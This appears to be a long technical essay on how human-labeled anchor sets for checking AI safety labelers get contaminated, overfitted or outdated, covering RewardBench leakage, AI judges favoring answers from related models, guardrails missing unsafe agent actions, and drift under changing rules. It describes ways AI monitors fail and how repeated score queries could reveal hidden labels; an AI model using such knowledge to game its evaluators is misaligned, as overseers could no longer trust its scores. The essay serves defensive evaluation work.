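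*Skywork-Reward* also documents a less obvious route. About a third of its 82,000 training pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset written entirely by a language model. The Magpie method gives a chatbot only the opening of a conversation, and the chatbot generates both the user's request and the reply. After the Skywork models reached the top of RewardBench, a public 2,985-prompt test of reward models, the RewardBench team told the Skywork researchers that about 5,000 of the Magpie Ultra prompts might overlap with the test. The team suspects that Llama 3.1 405B, the model behind Magpie Ultra, had been trained on those prompts. If so, it reproduced test questions from its training data, and they entered the Skywork data without anyone copying the test.

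Liu, Zeng and colleagues searched for shared runs of about seven to thirteen words, and found similar overlaps in other popular datasets.

| Training data | Training prompts flagged | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the flagged training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only about a third. The last column matters more for a team protecting an anchor set, because a single remaining copy can still expose an anchor. Some matches are probably harmless stock phrases.

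The overlap apparently did not raise the scores. After retraining on the cleaned data, the smaller Skywork model rose from 92.5% to 93.1% on RewardBench and the larger one from 93.8% to 94.3%. Their safety scores also rose, by 2.1 and 1.0 points. Removing every pair with a matching prompt gave almost the same results. The researchers suggest that the preferences in many of the deleted pairs conflicted with RewardBench's. That is plausible, because only the prompts had leaked. The Magpie pairs had different answers, ranked by another reward model, so they did not contain RewardBench's answer key.

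An overlap search can measure how much the labeler was exposed to the anchors, but not how much that exposure inflated its score. A leak is much more dangerous if it includes the answer and its human label as well as the prompt.

Word matching also misses reworded or translated anchors. Developers often have a model rewrite training examples to get more of them. A rewritten anchor may share no run of seven words with the original, but the labeler can still learn the verdict from it.

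### What happened when the test prompts were new

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) responded by building *RewardBench 2* mostly from unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. These make up about 70% of its 1,865 prompts. The team also compared the prompts with twenty widely used chatbot tests and ensured that none overlapped, but this check didn't cover the data used to train reward models.

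Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new test. This drop doesn't measure the effect of leakage, because the tasks are also harder. On RewardBench, a model chooses between two answers, while on most of *RewardBench 2* it must find the one good answer among four. A model that is right on 93% of pairs would find the best of four about 80% of the time if its three comparisons were independent, since 0.93³ ≈ 0.80. The new test also covers harder skills, such as following precise instructions.

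The 450 safety prompts came from an existing dataset, CoCoNot, which contains requests that a chatbot should sometimes refuse. The larger of the original Skywork models scored 93.8% overall on the old test and 75.8% on the new one, but its safety score rose from 92.0% to 94.2%. The model may be good at safety, the examples may be easy, or it may have trained on similar material. We can't tell which from these scores.

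Other results suggest more strongly that RewardBench scores had become less informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on various public datasets. Two of the models each scored 84.2% on RewardBench, but they scored 66.7% and 49.0% on *RewardBench 2*. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results when developers used the models to train a chatbot.

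Malik and colleagues also noticed that the two tests agreed less closely on outside developers' models than on models the team had trained itself. They mention that outside developers may have fitted their models to the first test. I would expect this pattern if they had, but it has another possible cause. The team deliberately trained some bad models, for instance by reversing preferences in the training data, and a wider range of quality makes any two tests agree more closely.

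### Human labels that began as a model's labels

To save time, a team may have a model propose a label for each anchor and ask people to correct the mistakes. Suppose the model is wrong on 10 of 100 anchors and the reviewers fix half of its mistakes. The final labels are then right on 95 anchors and repeat the model's mistakes on 5.

A perfect labeler would agree with 95 of these labels. An exact copy of the model that proposed them would also agree with 95, because it matches the 90 labels the model got right and the 5 mistakes that the reviewers let through. The two labelers get the same score on the anchors, even though the copy is wrong 10% of the time. If the model's outputs later help to train the labeler, its agreement may rise just because it has learned the same mistakes.

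*RewardBench 2* has a mild form of this risk, because GPT-4o helped to judge the safety answers, although people then verified every example. Malik and colleagues also used a training set of 270,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4o. If shared mistakes mattered much here, training on that set should have given an advantage on safety. Instead, it gave a safety score of 81.1%, compared with 88.0% for the Skywork data with the same starting model. The two sets differ in many other ways, so this rules out only a large effect.

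### A judge that favors its relatives

A labeler that favors answers from models related to it can also do well on untouched anchors while misjudging the answers that matter most. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 requests, trained small "student" models on each set of answers, and then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

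An impartial judge wouldn't favor the student it had taught. The researchers' bias score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. For example, if each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%.

For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, but −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. So the bias can be large, though it doesn't arise with every pair of models. It weakened as the judge and the teacher became less closely related:

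| Relation between judge and teacher | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges seem to have responded to style without knowing whose it was. When asked to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing, but a small classifier trained to tell three students apart was right 82% of the time. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, which cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

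One version of the experiment comes close to a labeling loop. The large models only chose between pairs of answers, and the students trained on those choices instead of copying answers the large models wrote. The bias score was then 5.2%, much lower than 23.6%. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who use a model only for labels, but less so for those who also train on its answers.

Li, Sun and colleagues measured general quality, not harm, but they found less bias on mathematics than on subjective questions, which is a reason to worry about harm labels. Suppose a labeler misses 10% of harmful answers from unrelated models and 20% of those from its own family, which includes the current chatbot. If unrelated models wrote all the anchors, the team will measure a miss rate of 10%, while the labeler misses 20% of the chatbot's harmful answers. Keeping the anchors secret doesn't prevent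 this.

### Choosing the luckiest prompt

Now suppose that no anchor leaks, but the developer tries 50 prompts for the labeler and keeps the one with the highest agreement on 300 anchors. Suppose also that all 50 prompts are equally good, with a true agreement of 85%. The chance error of each score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 300) ≈ 2.1 points.

The highest of 50 independent scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true score. The winner therefore appears to reach about 89.6%, which is 4.6 points too high through luck alone.

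Real prompts for the same model produce many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. If any two prompts give different labels on a share d of the n anchors, the chance error that differs between prompts has a standard deviation of √(d/(2n)). With d at 8%, the gain from picking the best of 50 prompts falls to 2.6 points.

| Prompts tried | Gain from luck, independent errors | Gain from luck, prompts differ on 8% of anchors |
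|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 200 | 5.7 points | 3.2 points |

The same thing happens when a developer picks among training settings or checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared eight training formulas on RewardBench itself, and the best five scored within half a point of each other. Later versions of their models reached 96.8%, but the researchers held them back, partly because they couldn't tell whether the scores reflected overfitting or real improvement.

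The effect of this selection on a drift check depends on when it happens. If the team picks a prompt that scored well partly by luck with the first labeler and then keeps that prompt, some of the luck will disappear with the next labeler, and the team may see a decline that never happened. If the team starts searching for prompts only later, luck can hide a real decline. Searching equally hard in every round would make the luck roughly cancel, but people search harder when a score is disappointing. A team that keeps trying prompts until the labeler regains its old score will always conclude that nothing has changed.

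The table also covers only blind trial and error. A developer who reads the labeler's mistakes on the anchors and adds an instruction to the prompt to fix each one can raise the score much further, because the prompt then contains something close to the answers.

### How OpenAI used a small gold set

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety grader that OpenAI researchers developed with a small set of human labels. The grader is a language model that estimates whether simple statements about a chatbot's answer are true, such as that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user. A formula turns these estimates into a reward for training the chatbot.

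The researchers hand-labeled 518 computer-generated answers, which they called the Gold set. Of these, 268 were for requests the chatbot should fulfill, 132 for requests it should briefly refuse, and 118 for requests it should refuse more gently, as when a user mentions self-harm. The researchers then used the set to adjust the grader's prompts by hand and to choose the thresholds that turned the grader's estimates into yes-or-no verdicts when they evaluated the finished chatbots.

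On the same 518 answers, the grader averaged 93.6% accuracy with the largest model and 74.8% with the next largest. Mu and colleagues recognized that using one grader for both training and evaluation could let the same errors affect both, and they cited its high accuracy on the Gold set as reassurance.

That is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the team had tuned the prompts on those answers. The tuning probably inflated the scores only modestly. Choosing the best of 50 unrelated prompts on a set of this size would add two or three points, although fixing individual mistakes could add more. Luck can't explain the 19-point gap between the two largest graders.

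Besides using the Gold set, the researchers judged answers to 353 other prompts without knowing which of three chatbots had written them. The human and automated evaluations ranked the chatbots in the same order, with the one trained on the new reward first. This supports the paper's main comparison, but 93.6% still isn't an estimate of the grader's accuracy on new answers.

The Gold set was explicitly meant for tuning, so using it that way was proper. But it would make a poor anchor set for checking the grader's successors, especially if the team kept tuning against it.

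Mu and colleagues were more cautious. Results varied a lot late in training, so they averaged each chatbot's scores over five checkpoints instead of reporting the best. Averaging avoids the upward bias that comes from picking the best of five equally good checkpoints.

### Limiting what each test gives away

Computer scientists have looked for ways to reuse a held-out set many times without fitting to it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed one called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It needs two sets of labeled examples from the same source, one that the developer can see and one that stays hidden. For each new prompt, a program compares the labeler's agreement on the two sets:

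- If the figures are close, the program returns the one for the visible set, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden examples.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer has probably fitted the prompt to the visible set. The program then returns the hidden figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

The program also adds noise to the threshold so that the developer can't work out the hidden labels from which answer it returns. Until the budget runs out, the answers stay close to the labeler's true agreement with high probability, even if the developer uses every earlier answer to decide what to try next. After that, the hidden set can no longer be used. The developer can ask a very large number of questions, provided that only a limited number of them use up any of the budget.

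The guarantee requires many human labels. Even for 50 prompts the developer fixed in advance, it takes about 1,500 anchors to be 95% sure that all 50 scores are within 3 points of the truth. With 300 anchors, the margin is nearly 7 points. Protecting against a developer who adapts to the results takes even more anchors. Thresholdout is also designed to hide differences smaller than its threshold, which may include the slow drift that a safety team wants to find.

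Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder, also in 2015, for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit many entries against the same hidden test. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best, so tiny, lucky gains don't raise a contestant's published score. The best published score stays close to the true one, with an error that grows very slowly with the number of entries. But the guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the test's size, so halving it takes about eight times as many examples, while halving ordinary chance error takes four times as many.

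The Ladder can't detect drift because it displays only the best score so far. If the best labeler scored 88% and a new one scores 80%, the Ladder still displays 88%. A team could use it to choose prompts, but would need the unfiltered score to see a decline.

### Has reuse done much harm in practice?

Reusing a test set inflates scores less than theory might suggest, at least in image recognition. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues reported building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled pictures that researchers had used for years to compare programs. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Yet the programs' ranking barely changed, and gains on the old pictures went with larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting their programs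 to the old tests, the newest programs should have lost most of their advantage on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new pictures were a little harder.

Also in 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared entrants' scores on two hidden test sets in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could check their progress repeatedly against one set, while the other was used once, at the end, to decide the winners. They found little evidence of serious overfitting.

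These findings suggest that reusing a test doesn't always make it worthless. They apply only partly to anchors, because the ImageNet test that researchers reuse is much larger, with 50,000 pictures. If 50 programs were all truly 85% accurate, the best score among them would be about 0.4 points too high by luck on a test of that size, compared with 4.6 points on 300 anchors. The studies also covered choosing among programs but not training on the test examples. The poor match between RewardBench scores and later results is a more relevant warning for AI labelers, though its cause isn't certain.

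### Which defenses are worth the trouble?

A separate tuning set is the easiest defense. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which refines instructions for AI judges, tuned on 500 of 1,763 *RewardBench 2* cases and tested on the other 1,263. A safety team can split its human labels the same way. When the anchors reveal a problem, the team can look for similar mistakes in the tuning set and fix those. Any statistical correction for the labeler's bias also needs its own examples. Li, Sun and colleagues reduced GPT-4's favoritism toward related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points with a correction that used a "held-out" set, so that set was in effect a tuning set.

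Private storage guards against the most common leaks. The team should keep the anchors out of shared folders and public releases, and keep the labeler's verdicts on them out of logs used for training. Anchors are harder to keep private when an outside provider runs the labeler, because the provider receives their text each time the team labels them. The team never has to share the human labels with the provider, though.

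If the anchors come from a public dataset, the team is relying on model developers not to train on them. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) builds its test from the validation portions of public datasets because developers usually leave those out of training, and it claims only that this reduces the risk of contamination to some extent. Even the previously unreleased prompts in *RewardBench 2* can end up in training data once they are public.

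Before every training round, it is worth searching the training data for items that resemble an anchor in wording or in meaning. If the search finds a copy of an anchor, the developer should delete the copy and keep the anchor. If the labeler has already trained on the copy, the developer can score the anchors it has seen separately from those it hasn't. In the opening example, the 60% of anchors that the labeler hadn't seen would show the true fall to 84%.

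Some test makers add a marker string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, to every file. Developers can search their training data for it, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. Finding the string is strong evidence of a leak, but its absence means little because someone may have copied or reworded the examples without including it.

Limiting how many anchor results a labeler's builders see, and in how much detail, protects against tuning to the anchors. Someone who can submit any labels for 300 anchors and see the exact score could change one label at a time, check whether the score went up or down, and know every human label after 301 tests. Nobody is likely to do this on purpose, but software that automatically searches for better prompts uses the same changes in score. To prevent this, one group can see the full results while the builders learn only whether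 the labeler passed. If monitoring stops at the first failure, ten rounds of testing have eleven possible outcomes, so the anchors can have little influence on the labeler. If the builders instead revise and retest after each failure, ten tests can produce 1,024 different sequences of passes and failures, so the anchors can have more influence.

These measures won't catch a leak that nobody suspects. To catch one, the team needs a second set of anchors, drawn at random from the same private pool and kept sealed. At the start, the team runs the first labeler on the sealed set and stores its labels without looking at them. Later, it can open the set and compare the old and new labelers on anchors never used for training or tuning. With 300 sealed anchors, and the two labelers disagreeing on 8% of them, the team would have about a 95% chance of detecting the fall from 90% to 84% that leakage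 had hidden on the regular set.

The gap between the two sets is also informative, because a labeler that scores 90.4% on the familiar anchors and 84% on the sealed ones has probably learned something specific to the familiar ones. This evidence is weaker, since the two sets contain different examples. With 300 anchors in each, a gap of that size would be statistically significant only about two times in three. The gap also appears only if the labeler has had no access to the sealed anchors. If both sets came from the same public dataset, they may have leaked together, in which case the labeler will do equally well on both.

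## Which changes can a fixed set not see?

A sealed second set can expose a leak, but it comes from the same pool as the regular anchors. If the pool has no Japanese conversations, neither set can show how the labeler handles Japanese. Some gaps like this exist from the first day, and others open later, when users start making different requests or people revise the rule for what counts as harmful.

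### Languages and categories that were never included

A team that builds its anchors from public safety datasets will mostly get English examples. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

Datasets described as covering many languages may contain little material in any one of them. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked what 20 datasets contain in Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no original Hausa or Swahili material on self-harm or sexual content, and nearly all the original material in both languages came from Twitter. Only one person assessed each dataset in each language, though a missing category is easier to verify than a quality rating.

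Translating English anchors only partly fills such gaps. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that translated English tests don't adequately represent harms rooted in a particular culture. Translation can also distort the safety policies that labelers work from. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project that machine-translated both conversations and safety policies. The Hausa conversations scored 93 for translation quality, but the Hausa policies scored only 66, below the project's threshold.

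A labeler's accuracy can differ a lot between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes. Two chatbots answered prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override their instructions. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people at the institutes checked its verdicts.

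People disagreed with 18.9% of the judge's verdicts in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. The rate was between 6% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less in Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay.

An English anchor set would not have revealed the Japanese figure. The amount of training text in each language doesn't explain the pattern, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. Some of the variation may come from individual annotators, because most languages had only a few. The Cantonese test also left out attempts to override instructions, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

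An average can hide a labeler's poor accuracy in one language even when the anchors include that language. If 90% of the anchors are in English and the labeler is right on 92% of those, it can be right on only 72% of the rest and still score 90% overall. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that pooled reliability figures across languages or relied on a method validated only in English. Reporting each language separately can reveal these gaps. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), AI judges agreed with people on more than 85% of responses in most languages but did noticeably worse in Igbo.

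### Mixed answers, long conversations and agents

Vij and colleagues found that the judge and human annotators disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked about testing its DNA. The chatbot explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human annotator thought the detail encouraged the test. An anchor set of flat refusals and openly harmful answers would not include this kind of response.

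It is harder to say how much of the disagreement between judges and people comes from borderline cases. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with human labels on 3,000 responses in South Asian languages and found a kappa of 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised kappa to 0.67. *IndicSafe* interprets this as evidence that many disagreements were borderline, but the increase is small.

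A fixed set that starts with enough borderline cases may later have too few. Answers that were borderline for the first labeler may be easy for the fifth, and other answers may be borderline instead. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes this problem in tests of language models, where a fixed set can have too few items near the limit of a new model's ability. It proposes generating new items near that limit and placing them on the original difficulty scale. To use this method for harm labels, people would have to judge the new items too.

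Anchors that contain one question and one answer can't test whether a labeler notices harm that only becomes apparent over a longer conversation. For example, someone might ask where a former partner works, when their shift ends and which route leads from there to the station. Each answer looks harmless alone. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers have concentrated on single exchanges. For Hausa and Swahili, Onuoha and colleagues found longer conversations in only one source, which was synthetic and machine-translated. They also cite a 2026 study in which attacks spread over several turns in such languages still produced harmful responses 42–71% of the time, although single translated requests had largely stopped working. Those figures measure chatbots rather than labelers, but a labeler would have to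 recognize such conversations as harmful.

AI agents take actions that text anchors don't cover. *OSGuard* (2026) tests guardrails, models that check each action an agent proposes to take on a computer and classify it as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified about 60% of the actions correctly and caught 48% of the unsafe ones. DeAction, a guardrail built on the same model, caught only 21% of the unsafe actions. Newer models may do better. But all the tested models did relatively well on ordinary actions from an existing benchmark, and Gemini made no mistakes on them. A team that used only those actions as anchors would have given Gemini a perfect score, however many unsafe actions it missed elsewhere.

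No anchor set can cover everything, but a team can state what its set leaves out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends mapping what can and can't be measured. For an anchor set, the map could be a table of languages, kinds of harm and formats that shows the number of anchors in each cell, even when that number is zero.

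### When new kinds of requests arrive

A set that covered everything at the start can still become outdated. Suppose a labeler is right on 90% of the answers it receives, and the anchors correctly show 90%. Then a new kind of request appears, perhaps about a drug that has just come onto the market, and the labeler is right on only 60% of the answers to it. If these answers make up a share s of the stream, the labeler's true accuracy is

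0.90 × (1 − s) + 0.60 × s = 0.90 − 0.30s.

When the new kind of request accounts for 30% of the answers, the labeler's overall accuracy has fallen to 81%. Its accuracy on the anchors is still 90%, because neither the labeler nor the anchors have changed. In a batch of 100,000 answers, the developer expects 10,000 wrong labels but gets 19,000, of which 12,000 are for the new kind of request.

A change in which chatbot is being judged can have a similar effect. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested an AI judge of hate speech on an older human-labeled set and on 900 new texts, 100 from each of nine language models. The judge agreed with people on 86.4% of the old set and 87.6% of the new texts, which suggests that the old set was still a good guide. But the judge disagreed with people on 36% of the texts by OPT, 22% of those by Dolly and 17% of those by GPT-4, and on none of the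 texts by two recent OpenAI models. If the stream shifted to equal numbers of texts from OPT, Dolly and GPT-4, agreement would drop to 75%, even though the judge and its result on the old set would stay the same.

In this case, the newest models were the easiest to judge, perhaps because they rarely write anything hateful. A team can't count on newer models being easy to judge, especially since Zhang and Yang found that a judge could change by a different amount on anchors than on ordinary material.

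### An unchanged judge on a changing stream

Kleinkop and colleagues tested how AI judges respond to a sudden change in the conversations they judge. They used FairBotBench, a collection of 600 German and English shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, and averaged the three ratings. They gave the judges streams of 500 conversation turns and abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-rated turns after turn 214.

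Their system revised the judge's prompt after turns 163 and 265. Between those revisions, the model and prompt stayed the same while the stream changed. The table gives the judge's average distance from the human rating for three of the methods on one type of stream.

| Judge and method of revising its prompt | Turns 164–214, before the shift | Turns 215–265, same prompt | Turns 266–417, after one revision | Turns 418–500, after another |
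|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewriting the scoring guide | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, choosing worked examples | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4, adding rules and examples | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

In the first row, the error rose by more than three-quarters although the judge didn't change. Anchors frozen before the shift would have shown only noise. In the second row, the unchanged judge moved closer to the human ratings, as did a judge that kept its starting prompt throughout. That judge's error isn't listed, but the reported percentage improvements imply that it fell from about 0.8 to 0.6. A changing stream can therefore make the same judge look better or worse.

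The rewritten scoring guides may have become too specialized for the earlier turns. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this consistent with their results but don't claim to have shown the cause.

Recalibration didn't always help at first. On another type of stream, the guide-rewriting method's error jumped from 0.36 to 1.10 at the shift, rose to 1.33 after the next revision, and fell to 0.44 only after the second. The way the system chose its guides may explain the delay. At turn 265, it wrote new guides using turns 164–265, but chose among them by testing on turns 96–163, which all came from before the shift. By the next revision, the test cases included turns from after the shift. A team that used an old anchor set to choose its labeler's prompt could likewise reject the prompts that handle new requests best.

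The later recovery depended on unusually good feedback. The system immediately received averaged human ratings for every turn, and the researchers acknowledge that real feedback would be late, incomplete and sometimes disputed. They also tried revising the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 rated turns reached 0.4. This lowered the overall error of the guide-rewriting method from 0.53 to 0.47, but requires a steady supply of new human ratings.

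Some of the gain over the original prompt may be unrelated to the shift. The starting prompt printed in the paper covers only bias, while the human score also covers toxicity and personalization. Revising the prompt could have corrected that mismatch on any stream. With only three sampled streams of each type, the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

### When people change the rule

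A revised rule can make the frozen labels wrong. The May 8, 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave, barred the assistant from providing material unsuitable for a workplace, such as extreme gore. The February 12, 2025 version still restricted extreme gore but made exceptions for contexts such as history and news. A graphic account of a massacre written for a history lesson could therefore break the earlier rule but satisfy the later one.

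Suppose 20 of 500 anchors are like this, and people labeled all 20 harmful under the earlier rule. The old labeler agrees with the human labels on 450 anchors, including 18 of these 20. The developer then retrains it to follow the new rule. It now marks all 20 harmless and labels every other anchor as before.

| | Agreement with the original labels | Agreement with labels under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
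| Old labeler | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Retrained labeler | 86.4% | 90.4% |

The retrained labeler's accuracy falls by 3.6 points when it is scored against the original labels. All 18 changed verdicts went from right to wrong, so McNemar's statistic is 18, far beyond what chance would explain. Against the revised labels, the same 18 changes raise accuracy by 3.6 points.

Labels can also become outdated even if no one revises the policy. Vij and colleagues mention a prompt about copying the poetry of T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. His copyright ended in Canada on January 1, 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for a violation there. A label from 2015 would have been out of date from that day, and the right label still depends on the country.

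People may even revise their standard while labeling. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues describe "criteria drift" in a study of nine practitioners who graded language model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria. In the institutes' joint test, annotators also sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again, and the organizers added a "not applicable" label partway through.

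Even a single rater can apply two standards within one set, so this problem is different from disagreement between raters. A team can reduce it by practicing on examples outside the set and settling the rule before labeling the anchors. If the rule changes anyway, the team should review the anchors it labeled before the change.

### Fresh audits, dated labels and new anchors

Auditing a fresh random sample of current answers is the most direct way to find errors that the anchors miss. In the example of the new drug, 200 fresh labels would measure the 81% accuracy with a standard error of 2.8 points. The nine-point gap from the accuracy on the anchors would be about three standard errors, so the team would probably notice it.

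The two checks are more useful together than either is alone.

| Frozen anchors | Fresh audit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Nothing has changed enough to detect |
| Steady | Agreement falls | Different answers are arriving, or raters are applying a new standard |
| Agreement falls | Steady | The labeler is following a revised rule, or has changed on material that is now rare |
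| Agreement falls | Agreement falls | The labeler has probably become worse |

When only the fresh audit shows a fall, the team can mix some old anchors into the raters' work without telling them. If the raters still give those anchors their original labels, new kinds of answers are the more likely explanation. If they now give many of them the opposite label, the standard has changed. This check can miss a change to the standard that affects only the new kinds of answers.

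However, a fresh audit is less precise than a frozen set for detecting labeler drift. With 90% agreement and 200 new labels in each of two rounds, the standard error of the change is 3.0 points. With 200 frozen anchors, it is 2.0 points if 8% of the labels flip between rounds. Ten rounds of audits would also need 2,000 human labels, compared with 200 for the frozen set.

Small random audits also detect new problems late. When the new drug accounts for only 5% of the stream, overall accuracy is 88.5%, which 200 labels can't distinguish from 90%. Only about ten of those labels would be for answers about the drug. A team that has noticed the new requests can have people label 100 answers about the drug. A result of 60%, give or take about 10 points, would make the problem obvious long before it caused a detectable drop in overall accuracy.

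When the standard changes, old anchors need new labels. The team should keep each original label and add the new one beside it, with the date and rule version. If it has also stored every labeler's verdicts, it can recalculate the whole history under either rule without rerunning any old labeler. In the gore example, people would need to relabel only the 20 affected anchors, plus a random sample of the others to check that the revision had no wider effect.

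Relabeling can't add a drug or a language that the set never contained, so the team needs new anchors to cover it. If the team replaces a fifth of the set every year, the set stays closer to the current stream, but a change in the score may come from the replacements rather than from drift in the labels. Examiners face the same problem when this year's students take a different test from last year's.

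### Linking a new set to an old one

Examiners often make scores on two tests comparable by putting some of the same questions in both. Suppose an old and a new anchor set each have 400 anchors and share 200 of them. The team no longer has access to the old labeler, which labeled only the old set.

| | Old labeler on the old set | New labeler on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| 200 shared anchors | 90% | 88% |
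| 200 other anchors | 90% | 80% |
| Whole set | 90% | 84% |

The overall score fell by six points, but agreement on the shared anchors fell by only two. Under the simplest linking method, those two points are due to the labeler and the other four to harder anchors, so the new labeler would have scored an estimated 88% on the old set.

This estimate assumes that the labeler changed by the same amount on the shared anchors as on the ones the team removed, which can easily be false. For example, the team might have removed the anchors about an old scam because nobody asks about it anymore. If retraining made the labeler much worse at recognizing that scam, the shared anchors wouldn't reveal the decline. The shared anchors should therefore cover every important kind of harm and a range of difficulty.

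The right labels for the shared anchors also have to stay the same. Suppose a revised rule changes the right label on 10 of the 200 shared anchors, and the new labeler correctly follows it. If the old labeler matched the original labels on all ten, the link will show a false loss of five percentage points. The team should relabel those ten anchors or leave them out of the link.

Small changes in individual anchors are less serious if they balance out. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) points out that when a link is fitted to all the shared items together, the set only needs to remain stable in aggregate. But a policy revision usually moves the affected labels in one direction, so its effects won't cancel.

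Chance also limits what a fixed set can detect. If 8% of labels flip on 200 shared anchors, the two-point change in the example has a standard error of two points. If the team replaces the anchors ten times and links each set only to the one before it, the standard error can grow to about 2 × √10 = 6.3 points. Keeping one group of anchors in every set avoids this, because the team can compare any two labelers directly on that group.

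### A larger test of linking

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, used a more elaborate link to compare language models on a growing collection of tests. Their model gives the probability that a language model answers question i correctly as

P = e^(a_i · θ + d_i) / (1 + e^(a_i · θ + d_i)).

Here θ is a list of the model's abilities, a_i describes how strongly question i depends on each ability, and d_i is higher for easier questions. The researchers first estimated these values from the answers of a group of reference models. They then kept the values for selected questions, which they also call anchors, fixed while estimating values for the questions in each new dataset. This kept scores from different times on the same scale.

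They tried this on the results of about 400 models. With 100 selected questions per dataset, they predicted a model's score on a full dataset to within 2–3 percentage points on average, and the error didn't grow noticeably as they added datasets. Averaging a model's scores on 100 random questions ranked the models almost as well. On a collection of six datasets, the predicted and true rankings correlated at 0.94 with linking and 0.91 with random questions.

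The choice of questions mattered more. Selecting only the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones gave much larger errors than selecting questions across the whole range. This supports including both easy and difficult cases among shared anchors.

The method may be hard to use for harm labels. Habba and colleagues used questions with fixed right answers. An error of 2–3 points is also as large as the slow drift a safety team may be looking for. On the six-dataset collection, 25 reference models were too few, and the predictions became reliable only with about 100. A safety team is unlikely to have 100 earlier labelers, though it could run many public models on its anchors instead.

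A team may not need linking if it can still run the old labeler. It can run that labeler on the new anchors and compare the old and new labelers on both sets. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that human examiners need linking partly because few people can answer every question, while language models don't tire or improve with practice. Linking is mainly useful when a provider has withdrawn the old model or the team has lost it.

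### How much of the set should stay fixed?

Freezing the anchor set keeps results comparable across training rounds, but renewing it would keep them relevant to current answers. The table is for a team that can afford 1,000 human labels over ten rounds, and it again assumes 90% agreement and an 8% flip rate.

| Use of 1,000 human labels | Smallest detectable labeler change | Margin on current accuracy |
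|---|---|---|
| 1,000 frozen anchors | 2.5 points | Unknown once the stream changes |
| 500 frozen anchors and 50 fresh labels per round | 3.5 points | ±8.3 points in each round |
| 100 fresh labels per round | About 12 points between two rounds | ±5.9 points in each round |

I would usually choose the mixed plan. It gives up only one point of sensitivity to labeler drift, and it can reveal a serious failure on new material. Fifty labels are too few to measure a modest decline, but combining four rounds reduces the margin of error to about 4 points, as long as the labeler and the stream haven't changed much over that period.

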